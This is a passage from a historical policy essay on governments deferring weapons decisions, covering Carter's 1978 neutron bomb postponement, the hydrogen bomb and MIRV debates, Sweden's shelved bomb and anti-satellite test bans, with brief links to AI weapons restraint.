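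The weapon's military value was also less certain than its supporters suggested. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, calculated that soldiers who received ten times a lethal dose could still fight for about half an hour, and that those who received just a lethal dose could fight for several hours and might live for weeks. NATO might have faced tank crews who knew they were dying and had nothing to lose. Vardamis expected commanders to fire neutron warheads alongside ordinary nuclear ones, and doubted that the new weapon would add much to deterrence.

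### A line in the budget

The idea of a neutron bomb was almost twenty years old when it caused an uproar in 1977. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017), the physicist Samuel Cohen worked it out in 1958, American scientists tested it in 1962, and the United States briefly fielded a version on an anti-missile system that it shut down in 1975. The Washington Post described such weapons in detail in 1959, and Congress debated them openly in the early 1960s. President Gerald Ford's administration approved new neutron warheads for the Lance missile, with a range of about 75 miles, and for the Army's eight-inch gun. American officials described the plan to NATO in 1976, and no ally objected.

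On 6 June 1977 Walter Pincus reported in the Washington Post that the budget of the agency that built nuclear weapons contained money for a "killer warhead". Neither Carter, in his fifth month as president, nor his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had known about it. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, later said that without Pincus the Army would have received the warheads and nobody would have noticed. The idea that the weapon killed people and spared buildings caught on at once, although the blast would still have destroyed anything nearby. To counter this image, American diplomats in Rome encouraged Italian newspapers to write of "new tactical ordnance". In August 1977 Americans still favoured building the weapon by 44 percent to 37, but by 1978 opposition had risen to 47 percent.

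The programme nearly failed in Congress. Senators met in closed session and voted 43 to 42 to leave the decision to Carter. *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola, 2015) sets out the conditions in the funding bill that Carter signed in August. Before production could start, he had to certify that it was in the national interest, and Congress then had 45 days to block it.

The president now had to sign the certification himself, so the warhead could no longer be treated as a routine replacement. Because the weapon was meant to defend Europe, Carter wanted European governments to say publicly that they needed it. On 16 August the White House announced that he would consult them before deciding.

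### Neither side would go first

Carter wanted the allies to agree to host the warheads before he ordered production. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (van Dijk, 2015) shows from declassified American, Dutch and German papers that Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, held that production was a decision for the Americans alone. He wanted NATO as a whole to decide on stationing the warheads only afterwards, and he did not want West Germany to be the only country to take them. For decades European leaders had been able to tell their critics that they accepted American nuclear weapons because the Americans thought them necessary, and Carter was asking them to give up that excuse.

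Schmidt had reason to be careful. In July 1977 Egon Bahr, a senior figure in Schmidt's own Social Democratic Party, had published an article asking whether humanity was going mad and calling the weapon a perversion of thought. In *Germany and the politics of the neutron bomb, 1975-1979*, Spohr Readman (2010) argues that the quarrel between Schmidt and Bahr turned a secret government matter into a public debate. In September Schmidt told Brzezinski that it would probably take two or three years to get a majority of his coalition to support stationing the warheads.

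In the Netherlands the opposition was broader. The Dutch Communist Party, which had just lost five of its seven seats in the lower house, started a campaign called "Stop the Neutron Bomb" with help from the Soviet Union and East Germany. The campaign eventually collected 1.2 million signatures. Churches joined, and many officials in the foreign and defence ministries privately shared the campaigners' view. The CIA regarded the campaign as a Soviet success but accepted that it built on strong existing anti-nuclear feeling.

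By November 1977 Carter's senior advisers had agreed that the United States should produce the warhead, but only if West Germany first agreed to take it. They also wanted to link it to arms control, as the Germans had suggested. Viola reports that Carter noted his approval in the margin of the record, particularly if production could be tied to the withdrawal of the SS-20, a new Soviet missile that could reach all of Western Europe.

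American officials presented the resulting bargain to NATO on 24 February 1978. The United States would announce production of neutron warheads, but would not station them in Europe if the Soviet Union did not deploy the SS-20 missile. The allies would support the announcement and say they were ready to accept the warheads if talks with Moscow failed. Fred Mulley, the British defence secretary, had already wondered why the Soviets would give anything up for a weapon that did not yet exist.

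The Dutch government could barely discuss the proposal. It had taken office in December with 77 of the 150 seats in the lower house, and some of its own members of parliament opposed the weapon. Roelof Kruisinga, the defence minister, contradicted the cabinet's position in parliament and resigned on 3 March, citing his conscience. Five days later the lower house passed a non-binding resolution against production. Dutch officials told their German counterparts that stationing neutron warheads in the Netherlands was out of the question.

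Negotiators found a way round this. NATO's secretary-general would announce that the alliance supported the plan, and governments that disliked it would say nothing. The announcement was due at a meeting on 20 March. The weekend before, Carter read what the allies were about to endorse, rejected it and called the meeting off. According to a handwritten note on a White House memorandum of 20 March, the West Germans, and even the Dutch and the Danes, responded that they had been ready and had got their people into line.

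For the next two weeks Carter leaned towards cancelling the weapon. His advisers argued against it, Schmidt sent an urgent cable, and Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, flew to Washington. On 4 April the New York Times reported that the president had decided against production, which alarmed the weapon's supporters in Congress. Three days later Carter announced that he would defer production.

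### The statement of 7 April 1978

In his statement on the warhead, Carter deferred "production of weapons with enhanced radiation effects". He said he would decide later whether to include those effects in America's modernised battlefield weapons, and that the degree of Soviet restraint would influence his decision. Meanwhile, he ordered the Defense Department to go ahead with the new Lance warhead and the eight-inch weapon, in a form that could take the enhanced radiation parts later. He also promised to consult the allies and continue strengthening NATO's forces.

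Carter therefore postponed only the neutron feature and let work on the weapons that would carry it continue. This made the decision easier to reverse, because a later president would only need to add parts to warheads that the Army was getting anyway. If Carter had stopped the whole programme, that president would have had to restart the design of two warheads.

Carter's condition was much weaker than the engineering. He referred to Soviet restraint in "conventional and nuclear arms programs and force deployments" that affected Western security, which covers almost everything the Soviet armed forces did. He set no date, gave no number of tanks or missiles and did not mention the SS-20, although it was specified in the bargain he had just rejected. Even clear restraint would only have "influenced" him. Soviet officials could not have worked out what to do to prevent production, and Americans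 who wanted production could not have proved that the Soviets had not met the condition. Nunn said that the United States was left with "an invisible bargaining chip".

There is also some doubt about how much Carter held back. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the new warheads needed a "special component" to become neutron weapons, and the government would not build it without a separate decision. Viola maintains that Carter had the critical components built between 1978 and 1980 but did not have them assembled. His best evidence is the record of a March 1980 conversation in which Carter told Franz Josef Strauss, the conservative premier of Bavaria, that the United States was "still building" the neutron bomb, including the containers for its tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuels the fusion. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan likewise said that the previous administration had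 authorised manufacture and kept the parts in separate places.

Both men had a motive to say this. Carter wanted to look firm in front of a conservative ally, and Reagan wanted his own decision to look like a small step. But they had no common interest in inventing the same story, so Viola is probably right about the main point. If so, the deferral was more limited than the public believed, because Carter's officials were quietly stocking parts for the weapon while his opponents accused him of giving it up.

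### Why Carter did it

Carter probably did not postpone the neutron bomb for moral reasons, though many people at the time thought he had. He was religious and had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons. Richard Burt, the reporter who broke the story of the president's reversal, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that the weapon ran counter to Carter's deep personal feelings. But Carter told an audience in Mississippi in July 1977 that he did not think the neutron bomb more wicked or immoral than the nuclear weapons both sides already had. Van Dijk finds no mention of moral qualms about it in Carter's memoirs or in a long 1982 interview. Carter also had the weapon's parts built, which he probably would not have done if he had thought it uniquely evil.

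Brzezinski wrote that Carter did not want the world to think of him as "an ogre". People quote this remark more often than any other to support the moral explanation, but it describes a worry about reputation, which Carter could have had even if he thought the weapon morally no worse than any other.

Others blamed the Dutch. Robert Hunter, who worked for Brzezinski, recalled in one interview that Genscher told Carter West Germany would take the warheads only if the Netherlands did, and that Carter concluded nobody would. In another interview, Hunter named Belgium instead of the Netherlands. The records of the 4 April meeting describe a less dramatic exchange. Carter asked which governments would commit themselves publicly and whether West Germany would act alone. Genscher repeated that another ally had to take part and claimed that the Dutch position was still open.

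Van Dijk finds no sign that Carter ever singled out the Dutch as his main reason for the postponement, and concludes that they were "only the weakest in a NATO chain full of weak links". This supports a more modest claim than his description of the Netherlands as the weak link in NATO's effort. The Dutch still mattered because the Germans insisted on a second host, and for military reasons only Belgium and the Netherlands were likely candidates. Once the Dutch had ruled themselves out, meeting the German condition depended on the Belgians, who were not eager either.

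European reluctance in general is harder to dismiss, although supporters of the weapon tried. Nunn complained that the allies had done what the Americans asked. They had, but they had agreed only to support an announcement, most of them by keeping quiet. West Germany was the only country to offer its territory, and only on the condition that another country did the same. Carter had good reason to suspect that he might produce the warhead, take the blame for it and then have nowhere to deploy it.

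Viola argues that Carter came to believe that any use of the warhead could lead to all-out nuclear war, and that its military value was therefore small and the political damage from producing it too great. Viola rejects the moral and European explanations. Carter's own statements are good evidence that he was torn. On 11 July 1977 he wrote to a senator that the weapon would strengthen deterrence, and the next day he told reporters that using it could lead to a worldwide holocaust.

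Viola sometimes goes further and writes that Carter did not think the warhead militarily useful at all. This is hard to believe, because a note Viola quotes shows that in August 1978, four months after the deferral, Carter told Brzezinski he would be willing to produce and deploy the weapon "if Europeans will commit to accept them".

Viola's comparison of political harm with military gain is therefore the best explanation available, but it should also account for the role of European governments. The political harm to Carter was large because he expected to bear it alone, and it would have been smaller if several governments had publicly asked for the warhead. The note of August 1978 suggests that such requests would have been enough to change his mind.

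None of this explains why Carter waited until the last weekend. Burt thought that officials below cabinet level had gone ahead with a plan Carter never liked, and that Carter realised only in mid-March that it would commit him to production. Brzezinski later took some of the blame for not keeping Carter informed. Several people also pointed to Andrew Young, the American ambassador to the United Nations, who opposed the weapon and was close to Carter. In 1978 Burt doubted Young's influence, but in a 2014 interview with van Dijk he called it crucial. Brown also called it crucial.

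### From deferral to destruction

The reaction was harsh. A Paris newspaper said Carter had given in to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and a London one called Carter weak and scared. Ford attacked the decision, and Nunn said he had not seen greater disarray in NATO since entering the Senate. Schmidt, who had persuaded his cabinet to accept the warhead at some political risk, felt that the Americans had broken their side of the bargain. Carter also had defenders. Sixty-two members of the House of Representatives had signed a letter urging him to stand firm, and Burt believed the Dutch and Norwegian governments were privately relieved.

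Brezhnev replied that the Soviet Union would not produce neutron weapons either, and proposed that both countries ban them. Carter declined, pointing out that the Soviets had no use for the weapon because nobody was threatening them with huge tank armies. His reasoning was sound, since a ban would have taken away an American option while barely limiting the Soviet Union. The Soviets meanwhile kept deploying SS-20 missiles, and by early 1981 they were adding about one a week.

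Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Few people in Washington would then have described Soviet policy as restrained, yet Carter still did not order the final step. The condition he set in April 1978 had not led the Soviets to hold back, and it did not commit him to act if they failed to.

In February 1981 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, said that the new administration would probably want to put the neutron bomb in Europe. Allied governments, already struggling to defend NATO's 1979 decision to station new medium-range missiles on their territory, did not want to repeat the argument. Reagan spared them that argument by not asking them for anything. In August 1981 he announced that the United States would produce the warheads and store them at home, and Schmidt endorsed the decision.

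American factories had built 380 of the Lance version by early 1983, but the United States never fielded neutron warheads with the forces in Europe, for whom they were designed. France began producing its own neutron weapon in 1982 and cancelled it four years later. When the Soviet threat to Western Europe faded, President George H. W. Bush ordered all American short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons eliminated in September 1991. The Energy Department destroyed the last neutron shell in 2003.

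### The decision and its handling

The deferral kept open the option of producing the neutron bomb. Reagan could order production within months of taking office because the warheads had been designed to accept the missing parts and, if Viola is right, most of those parts already existed. The delay appears to have done little military harm. No war broke out in Europe in those three years, and NATO still had thousands of other nuclear weapons there.

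The postponement had almost no influence on the Soviet Union. Brezhnev promised not to build a neutron bomb, which he did not need, and the SS-20 programme continued. The rejected bargain would probably not have done better, because the Soviets had refused to discuss the SS-20 in connection with the neutron bomb, and their news agency said that the missile had "no relation" to it.

Most of the damage was to relations within NATO, and most of that came from how the Carter administration handled the decision. In July 1977 Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, told Carter that the Europeans would accept the weapon if he pressed them, but would "breathe easier" if he cancelled it. By September most allied governments were saying they would prefer a decision either way to a long delay. Carter could probably have dropped or postponed the warhead that autumn with little damage abroad. Instead his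 officials spent months persuading reluctant governments to take a political risk, and he backed out two days before the announcement. Schmidt would have had much less reason to feel betrayed if nobody had asked him to commit himself.

Reagan went further than Carter by producing the neutron warhead and storing it in the United States. He still caused far less trouble among the allies, because he did not ask them to share responsibility for the decision. It also helped that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had hardened opinion and that protesters had bigger missiles to oppose. But Carter could have produced and stored the warhead at home too, at least once he had made his certification to Congress, and there is little sign that his advisers seriously considered it.

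Once the Soviet campaign had begun, even a tactfully handled decision against production would have looked like a concession to it. Leslie Gelb, a senior State Department official, warned in December 1977 that people might conclude from a delay that Eastern propaganda was enough to stop NATO from arming itself. The outcome did encourage peace campaigners, and van Dijk regards the affair as the start of the much larger protests of the early 1980s. In 1979, Vance and Brown worried that European leaders had become reluctant to publicly support any American plan for new nuclear weapons.

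If Carter had accepted the bargain in March 1978, the Soviets would probably have refused to give up the SS-20. Schmidt would then have needed a second country to take the warheads, and the Dutch had already told officials that they would not. Carter's critics tended to compare what happened with what would have happened if the plan had succeeded.

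## What became of other decisions to wait?

Carter postponed a warhead that American engineers had already designed. Others have tried to hold weapons back at earlier and later stages, with mixed results. Scientists advised Truman against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and the Senate called for a halt to missiles with several warheads in 1970, but the government went ahead with both. Sweden put off a decision on nuclear weapons for about ten years, until it no longer wanted them. Congress stopped tests of an anti-satellite missile in 1985, and the Air Force gave up the missile a little over two years later.

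### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–52

In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet test, as Carl Robichaud recounts in the magazine Asterisk. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted to stay ahead by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Edward Teller and several other physicists lobbied for a crash programme, as did Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

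The Commission turned to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949). Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired it, and eight of its nine members met in Washington on the last weekend of October. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but the only way to be sure a design worked was to build and explode it. A working design would have no natural limit to its power, because engineers could add more deuterium, which was cheap. The members expected that a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry would devastate hundreds of square miles, but they were not sure it would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs did.

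None of the eight supported the crash programme, but in the same report they asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons for use on the battlefield.

They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the Super. They argued that using it would slaughter civilians on a vast scale, that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. They also hoped the United States could set an example by holding back. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought American instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that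 broke the pledge.

The six proposed renouncing the super bomb, whereas Fermi and Rabi's plan was closer to a moratorium that would last as long as the Soviets observed it. Oppenheimer later blurred this difference at the 1954 hearing on his security clearance. He testified, in a passage reprinted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that he and his colleagues had told the Commission their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". When his questioner reminded him of the sentence saying that a super bomb should never be produced, Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the whole programme, not just the crash effort. The six had also written that the world would be better off without a demonstration until "the present climate of world opinion changes", which leaves some room for a later decision but doesn't indicate when it might come.

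The commissioners split three to two against the Super. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they acknowledged that they could not settle the question themselves. Truman referred it to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, who opposed the weapon. According to a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, the three met as a committee only twice, and a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already persuaded Truman by mid-January. The chiefs wrote that a Soviet monopoly "would be intolerable" and that American restraint would not prevent it, though they did not ask for a crash programme.

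Acheson's draft recommendation contained a paragraph that deferred the decision on development, and he took it out to satisfy Johnson. On 31 January 1950 the three men took the recommendation to Truman in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, they nodded, and he replied that "we have no choice".

Truman's question was reasonable, but, as with Lapwing, it also mattered whether hurrying would stop the rival or reduce the harm it could do. Oppenheimer's majority had argued that it would do neither. Whether they were right about the harm depended on how many atomic bombs the United States had, which few of the people advising on the decision knew. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, never asked for the number. The majority also hoped to set an example, but their case for this was much weaker. Acheson could not see why Stalin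 would follow it, and Bundy, who admired Oppenheimer, agreed that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason.

Bundy believed that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but that he should have had a third, which was to propose that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. The United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. It could have policed a ban the same way, without the inspectors Stalin would never have accepted. Since neither government could trust an untested design, a ban on tests would have held back the weapon, while theoretical work on both sides could have continued in case either country decided to build it later. Fermi and Rabi had come very close to this idea, but nobody asked them to develop it.

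Secrecy was partly to blame, because Oppenheimer's committee kept silent as the rules required while the Super's supporters lobbied, and Truman wanted to decide before the public began to argue. Oppenheimer also warned Kennan that any arms-control plan looser than the existing American one would take too long to get through the government. As late as 21 October, Oppenheimer had called exploration of the Super unavoidable, so Bundy reluctantly suspected that anger at the lobbyists had pushed him into a flat opposition that was easy to reject. But *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that such reversals were common, which makes a sudden change of mind less out of character than Bundy implied. Oppenheimer and Fermi both supported the weapon during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and turned against it in October 1949.

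The last chance to wait came in 1952. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a workable design the year before, and the Commission had scheduled a full-scale test, called Mike, for 1 November at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific. The device weighed about 80 tons, too heavy for any aircraft to drop, and officials expected that putting a weapon into the stockpile would take another 18 months after a successful test. Acheson had appointed a panel to advise him on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists its members as Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush (who had overseen American science during the war), Allen Dulles of the CIA, and two others. Bundy, then a young Harvard professor, was the panel's secretary.

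The panel argued in a secret paper for postponing the test. Until someone exploded a hydrogen bomb, it reasoned, the American and Soviet governments could still agree not to, and each could detect a violation by the other. An American success would give the Soviets much less reason to stop where they were, and fallout from the explosion might help their scientists. Americans were also due to elect a new president three days after the test, and he would have to deal with the consequences. Postponing the test would still have let a later president order it.

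Bush took the case for delaying the test to Acheson, who would not try to change a plan with so much technical success and political support behind it. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, wanted officials to drop the idea and destroy any papers about it. According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban, and Truman saw a separate suggestion to wait until after the election as an attempt to let politics affect national security. Mike exploded on schedule with a force of about ten million tons of TNT.

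Officials did accept delay when it promised a better bomb. Only seven weeks later, in the Atomic Energy Commission's *The Thermonuclear Weapon Test Program* (1952), planners recommended putting off the next test series until the spring of 1954 so that designers could use the results of smaller tests.

### Would waiting have been safe?

The Soviet Union exploded its first device to use fusion in August 1953, nine months after Mike, and Strauss took this as proof that Truman had acted just in time. He was probably wrong, because the Soviets did not test a true superbomb until November 1955. The 1953 device was somewhat less powerful than a pure atomic bomb the Americans had tested in November 1952, and its design could not be enlarged without limit.

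Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, worked out what might have happened if the United States had followed Oppenheimer's advice. In his worst plausible case, the Americans started a hydrogen bomb programme only after the Soviet explosion of August 1953, while the Soviets kept to their actual timetable. York estimated that the Americans would have tested a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956, within a few months of the Soviets. He concluded that a few months either way would not have upset the balance, because it takes years to turn a successful test into a large stockpile, and the United States had larger factories and far more atomic bombs.

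York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because without Mike they would not have known that a much better design existed or had fallout from the test to study. Soviet weapons scientists later denied learning anything useful from the fallout. If that is true, York's more optimistic case loses some of its support, but his worst case doesn't depend on the fallout.

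The Soviet record offers much less support for the hope of leading by example. Soviet physicists were already working on the 1953 design before Truman made his decision. Andrei Sakharov, who did more than anyone to create it, later wrote that Stalin and his circle would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on regardless. So the United States could probably have waited safely, but waiting unilaterally would not have restrained the Soviet Union. Nobody asked Stalin to accept a test ban that each side could police from its own territory, so we don't know whether he would have agreed. He died four months after the Mike test, so even a short postponement would have left the question to new leaders in both countries, though the panel could not have foreseen that.

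Bundy accepted York's technical case but still thought no president could have taken the advice. If the United States had decided unilaterally to stay out and the Soviets had then appeared to break through first, the political damage at home would have been enormous, whatever the size of the atomic stockpile. For Truman, the political risk of waiting was separate from the military risk and much larger.

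### Missiles with several warheads, 1969–70

In August 1968 the United States began testing missiles that could each carry several warheads, called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), and send them to different targets. The Air Force and Navy valued MIRVs because the same number of missiles could hit many more targets, and because a large number of warheads could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

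Opponents feared that once both sides had missiles with multiple warheads, each would have more reason to fire first in a crisis, before losing its own missiles, because one missile could destroy several others in their silos. Timing was also a problem, much as it had been in 1952. Satellite photographs could show silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. Other countries could observe flight tests, however, so a halt would be easy to check only if it came before the tests had proved the system.

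Some Republicans and Democrats in Congress supported a pause in new strategic weapons. The Congressional Record (1969) lists a House resolution from July of that year seeking limits on strategic weapons and a suspension of test flights of re-entry vehicles. In the Senate, two Republicans, Edward Brooke and John Sherman Cooper, sponsored a broader resolution for a freeze on testing and deploying new strategic weapons. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, told the Senate on 9 April 1970 that his party's policy committee supported it, and he stressed that the freeze must be mutual (Congressional Record, 1970). The Democrats argued that the United States and the Soviet Union already had enough weapons, and that new ones could upset the balance and complicate the arms talks about to resume in Vienna.

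The Senate adopted the resolution that day by 72 votes to 6. It had no legal force, and President Richard Nixon did not stop the programme. In June the Air Force began putting the first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into silos in North Dakota.

American negotiators proposed a MIRV ban at the Vienna talks, but they attached a demand for inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow was sure to refuse. Soviet negotiators proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. By then the Americans had been testing for 20 months, and the Soviets had yet to fly a comparable system. A freeze on tests would therefore have left the Soviet Union permanently behind in a technology the United States had nearly mastered. The best time for a mutual halt was before American testing began in August 1968, but few senators had heard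 of the weapon then.

The American lead was short. The Soviets tested MIRVs in 1973 and started deploying them within about two years, sooner than Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had expected. Soviet missiles were bigger than American ones and could eventually carry more warheads. In the 1980s American officials worried that the Soviets could use MIRVs, which the United States had introduced, in a surprise attack on American silos.

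Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes Kissinger telling reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". This is strong evidence that he regretted the decision, but little evidence of whether a ban had been available. His later account shows that it was hard to agree even on numbers. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger recalls that in March 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a limit of 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger thought an advantage of 100 too small, because the Soviets had more missiles and bombers overall, and held out for a wider gap. He admits that the Soviets later passed the limit of 1,000 that he and his colleagues had "thought intolerable". He blames the lack of an agreement largely on Watergate and a divided government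 in Washington, but he had an interest in that explanation because he had turned the offer down himself.

### Sweden's postponed bomb

Sweden put off its decision on nuclear weapons without fearing that a rival would get them first, because the Soviet Union already had them. In 1954 Nils Swedlund, the supreme commander, began arguing publicly that his forces needed small nuclear weapons to destroy an invasion fleet in port or on the beaches. The idea was plausible because Sweden belonged to no alliance and had good physicists, its own uranium and plans for reactors that could make plutonium. As late as 1963, according to Robichaud, the American defence secretary put Sweden on a list of eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years.

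The Social Democrats, who governed Sweden throughout this period, were badly split over the bomb. Tage Erlander, the prime minister, at first leaned towards it. Östen Undén, his foreign minister, firmly opposed it, and in 1956 the party's women's federation also came out against it. The Conservatives wanted the bomb. If Erlander approved it, he risked breaking up his own party, and if he rejected it, he would give the opposition an issue and offend the armed forces.

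He chose to do neither. In 1958 the government refused to fund research aimed directly at designing a bomb but expanded what it called protection research, which officially dealt with how to survive a nuclear attack. A party working group, with the young Olof Palme as its secretary, then recommended postponing the decision to preserve Sweden's freedom of action. Supporters of the bomb could tell themselves that the work was continuing and opponents could say that nobody was building one, and both were partly right. Protection research taught scientists much of what a bomb designer would want to know, because they had to understand a good deal about how a bomb works to predict what it would do.

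The arguments changed while the Swedish government waited. A bomb programme would have competed for money with aircraft, ships and tanks, and officers who favoured nuclear weapons in general became less keen when they saw what their own service might lose. By the mid-1960s the military leadership had stopped pressing for them. Swedish planners also reasoned that the Soviet Union would attack Sweden only as part of a wider war, when it would need most of its forces against NATO, and that the United States would probably not let Sweden fall. The United States discouraged a Swedish bomb and supplied nuclear technology on condition that Sweden use it for peaceful purposes.

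Robichaud describes American protection as a bargain in which allies gave up nuclear ambitions in return for a guarantee. Sweden had no guarantee, since it was neutral and could not openly ask for one. Its leaders relied on their judgment of what the Americans would do out of self-interest. This cost less than building a bomb, but it would have put Sweden in danger if they were wrong.

In August 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and its deferral became a renunciation. Sweden's government and armed forces had largely lost interest in the weapon by the time the treaty was ready, so the treaty did not force this outcome. Robichaud calls the treaty in its early years "more signal than barrier". Sweden still gained something by signing, since other countries that might have built a bomb were making the same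 promise. Signing also made it much harder for Sweden to change its mind later.

The deferral worked as it was supposed to, in that the government used the time to learn things that affected its decision, including what the weapon would cost the other services, how much the Americans were likely to help, and whether enough other countries would also give up the bomb. But the choice did not stay equally open. Each year without a bomb programme left the reactors less suited to making plutonium and the bomb's supporters with less to defend, and Erlander's government was under no pressure to set a deadline for its decision.

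### Anti-satellite weapons

Between 1968 and 1982 the Soviet Union repeatedly tested a weapon that manoeuvred close to a satellite and exploded. The US Air Force developed a quicker weapon, a small missile that an F-15 fighter launched from high altitude to ram its target. American commanders particularly wanted to be able to destroy the Soviet satellites that tracked their ships.

The critics in Congress thought the United States had more to lose than to gain from anti-satellite tests. Its forces depended more heavily on satellites than Soviet forces did, and tests by both sides would make each better at destroying them. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as others held back. The Reagan administration doubted that anyone could verify a treaty, and pointed out that the Soviets already had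 a working weapon while the Americans did not.

In a test on 13 September 1985, an F-15 destroyed an American research satellite. In December Congress barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. This condition was much clearer than the one Carter had attached to the neutron bomb, because it depended on whether the Soviets attacked another satellite in a test. They did not, and Congress renewed the ban in the following years.

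The missile had hit only one satellite. The Air Force could still fire it at an empty point in space, but could not prove that it would reliably hit a satellite. The estimated cost rose steeply, the planned force shrank, and the administration cancelled the programme in 1988. The ban soon lapsed. Supporters of the weapon blamed Congress and others blamed the cost, but the two causes are hard to separate, because the high cost and the lack of successful tests together made the missile easy to cancel. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes a similar process in nuclear power. Rules and protests limited construction, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make plants cheaper and safer, and the high price became another reason not to build.

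The United States had regained the ability to destroy satellites by February 2008, when a Navy cruiser shot down a failing American spy satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor. China had destroyed one of its own satellites the year before. India did the same in 2019, as did Russia in November 2021, and the Russian test left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track.

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth to their target without first going into orbit. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had done so. China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained, so of the four countries that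 had destroyed satellites with such missiles, only the United States had promised to stop.

The promise does not cover possessing the missiles, testing them with deliberate misses, jamming, or weapons that approach a satellite in orbit. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, so it was halting destructive tests rather than delaying a weapon. Still, debris threatens every country's satellites, and the United States had the most, so it could benefit from its own restraint even if Russia and China never joined.

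### What the cases can show

People remember these decisions because someone made a public fuss about them or because historians later found the papers. The same is true of the neutron bomb, of binary chemical weapons, whose two ingredients mix only in flight, and of the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61. These cases are not a random sample of the times a government thought about waiting, and no full list of those times exists. The two failures and two successes here therefore don't show that delay works half the time.

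It isn't even clear whether the missing cases are mostly successes or failures. A government that quietly shelves a weapon leaves little for historians to find, so there may be many successful delays that nobody has noticed. But an official who proposes a delay and is refused the same day also leaves little evidence. If officials had destroyed the papers on postponing Mike, as Lovett wanted in 1952, one of the best-known failures would be missing too.

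A wider search by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has the same problem. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then investigate the promising ones. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it favours striking examples and cannot show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* examines geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Weapons appear only on a list of plausible cases that AI Impacts has not yet studied.

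None of the four weapons cases clearly meets this strict definition. Oppenheimer's majority cited the danger to mankind, but Truman rejected their advice. Nixon went ahead with MIRVs. The delay held in the other two cases, but the country that waited had selfish reasons to do so. Sweden gave up the bomb largely because of what it would have cost Sweden, and many in Congress opposed anti-satellite tests because American satellites were vulnerable. AI Impacts raises a related doubt about its own examples, since it is often unclear who would have captured the benefits and so whether anyone was tempted.

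A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. In 1960 Denis Healey, a future British defence secretary, wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. People who think an AI weapon is inevitable often reason the same way. Sweden, which was then putting off its decision, shows that the pattern could break. Its government delayed by paying for research that both sides of a divided party could accept. We can't learn from this one case how many other governments tried the same compromise and ended up with the bomb.

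## Who at home can impose a delay or end it?

Few leaders control the timing of a weapons decision as completely as Erlander did in Sweden. Most governments need several people to agree before a weapon reaches the forces, and each of them may be able to delay it. Germany's Social Democrats helped keep armed drones out of the German forces for more than eight years. In 2026 Anthropic tried to rule out two military uses of Claude, and within about seven months the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing the model.

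### Presidents, chancellors and defence ministers

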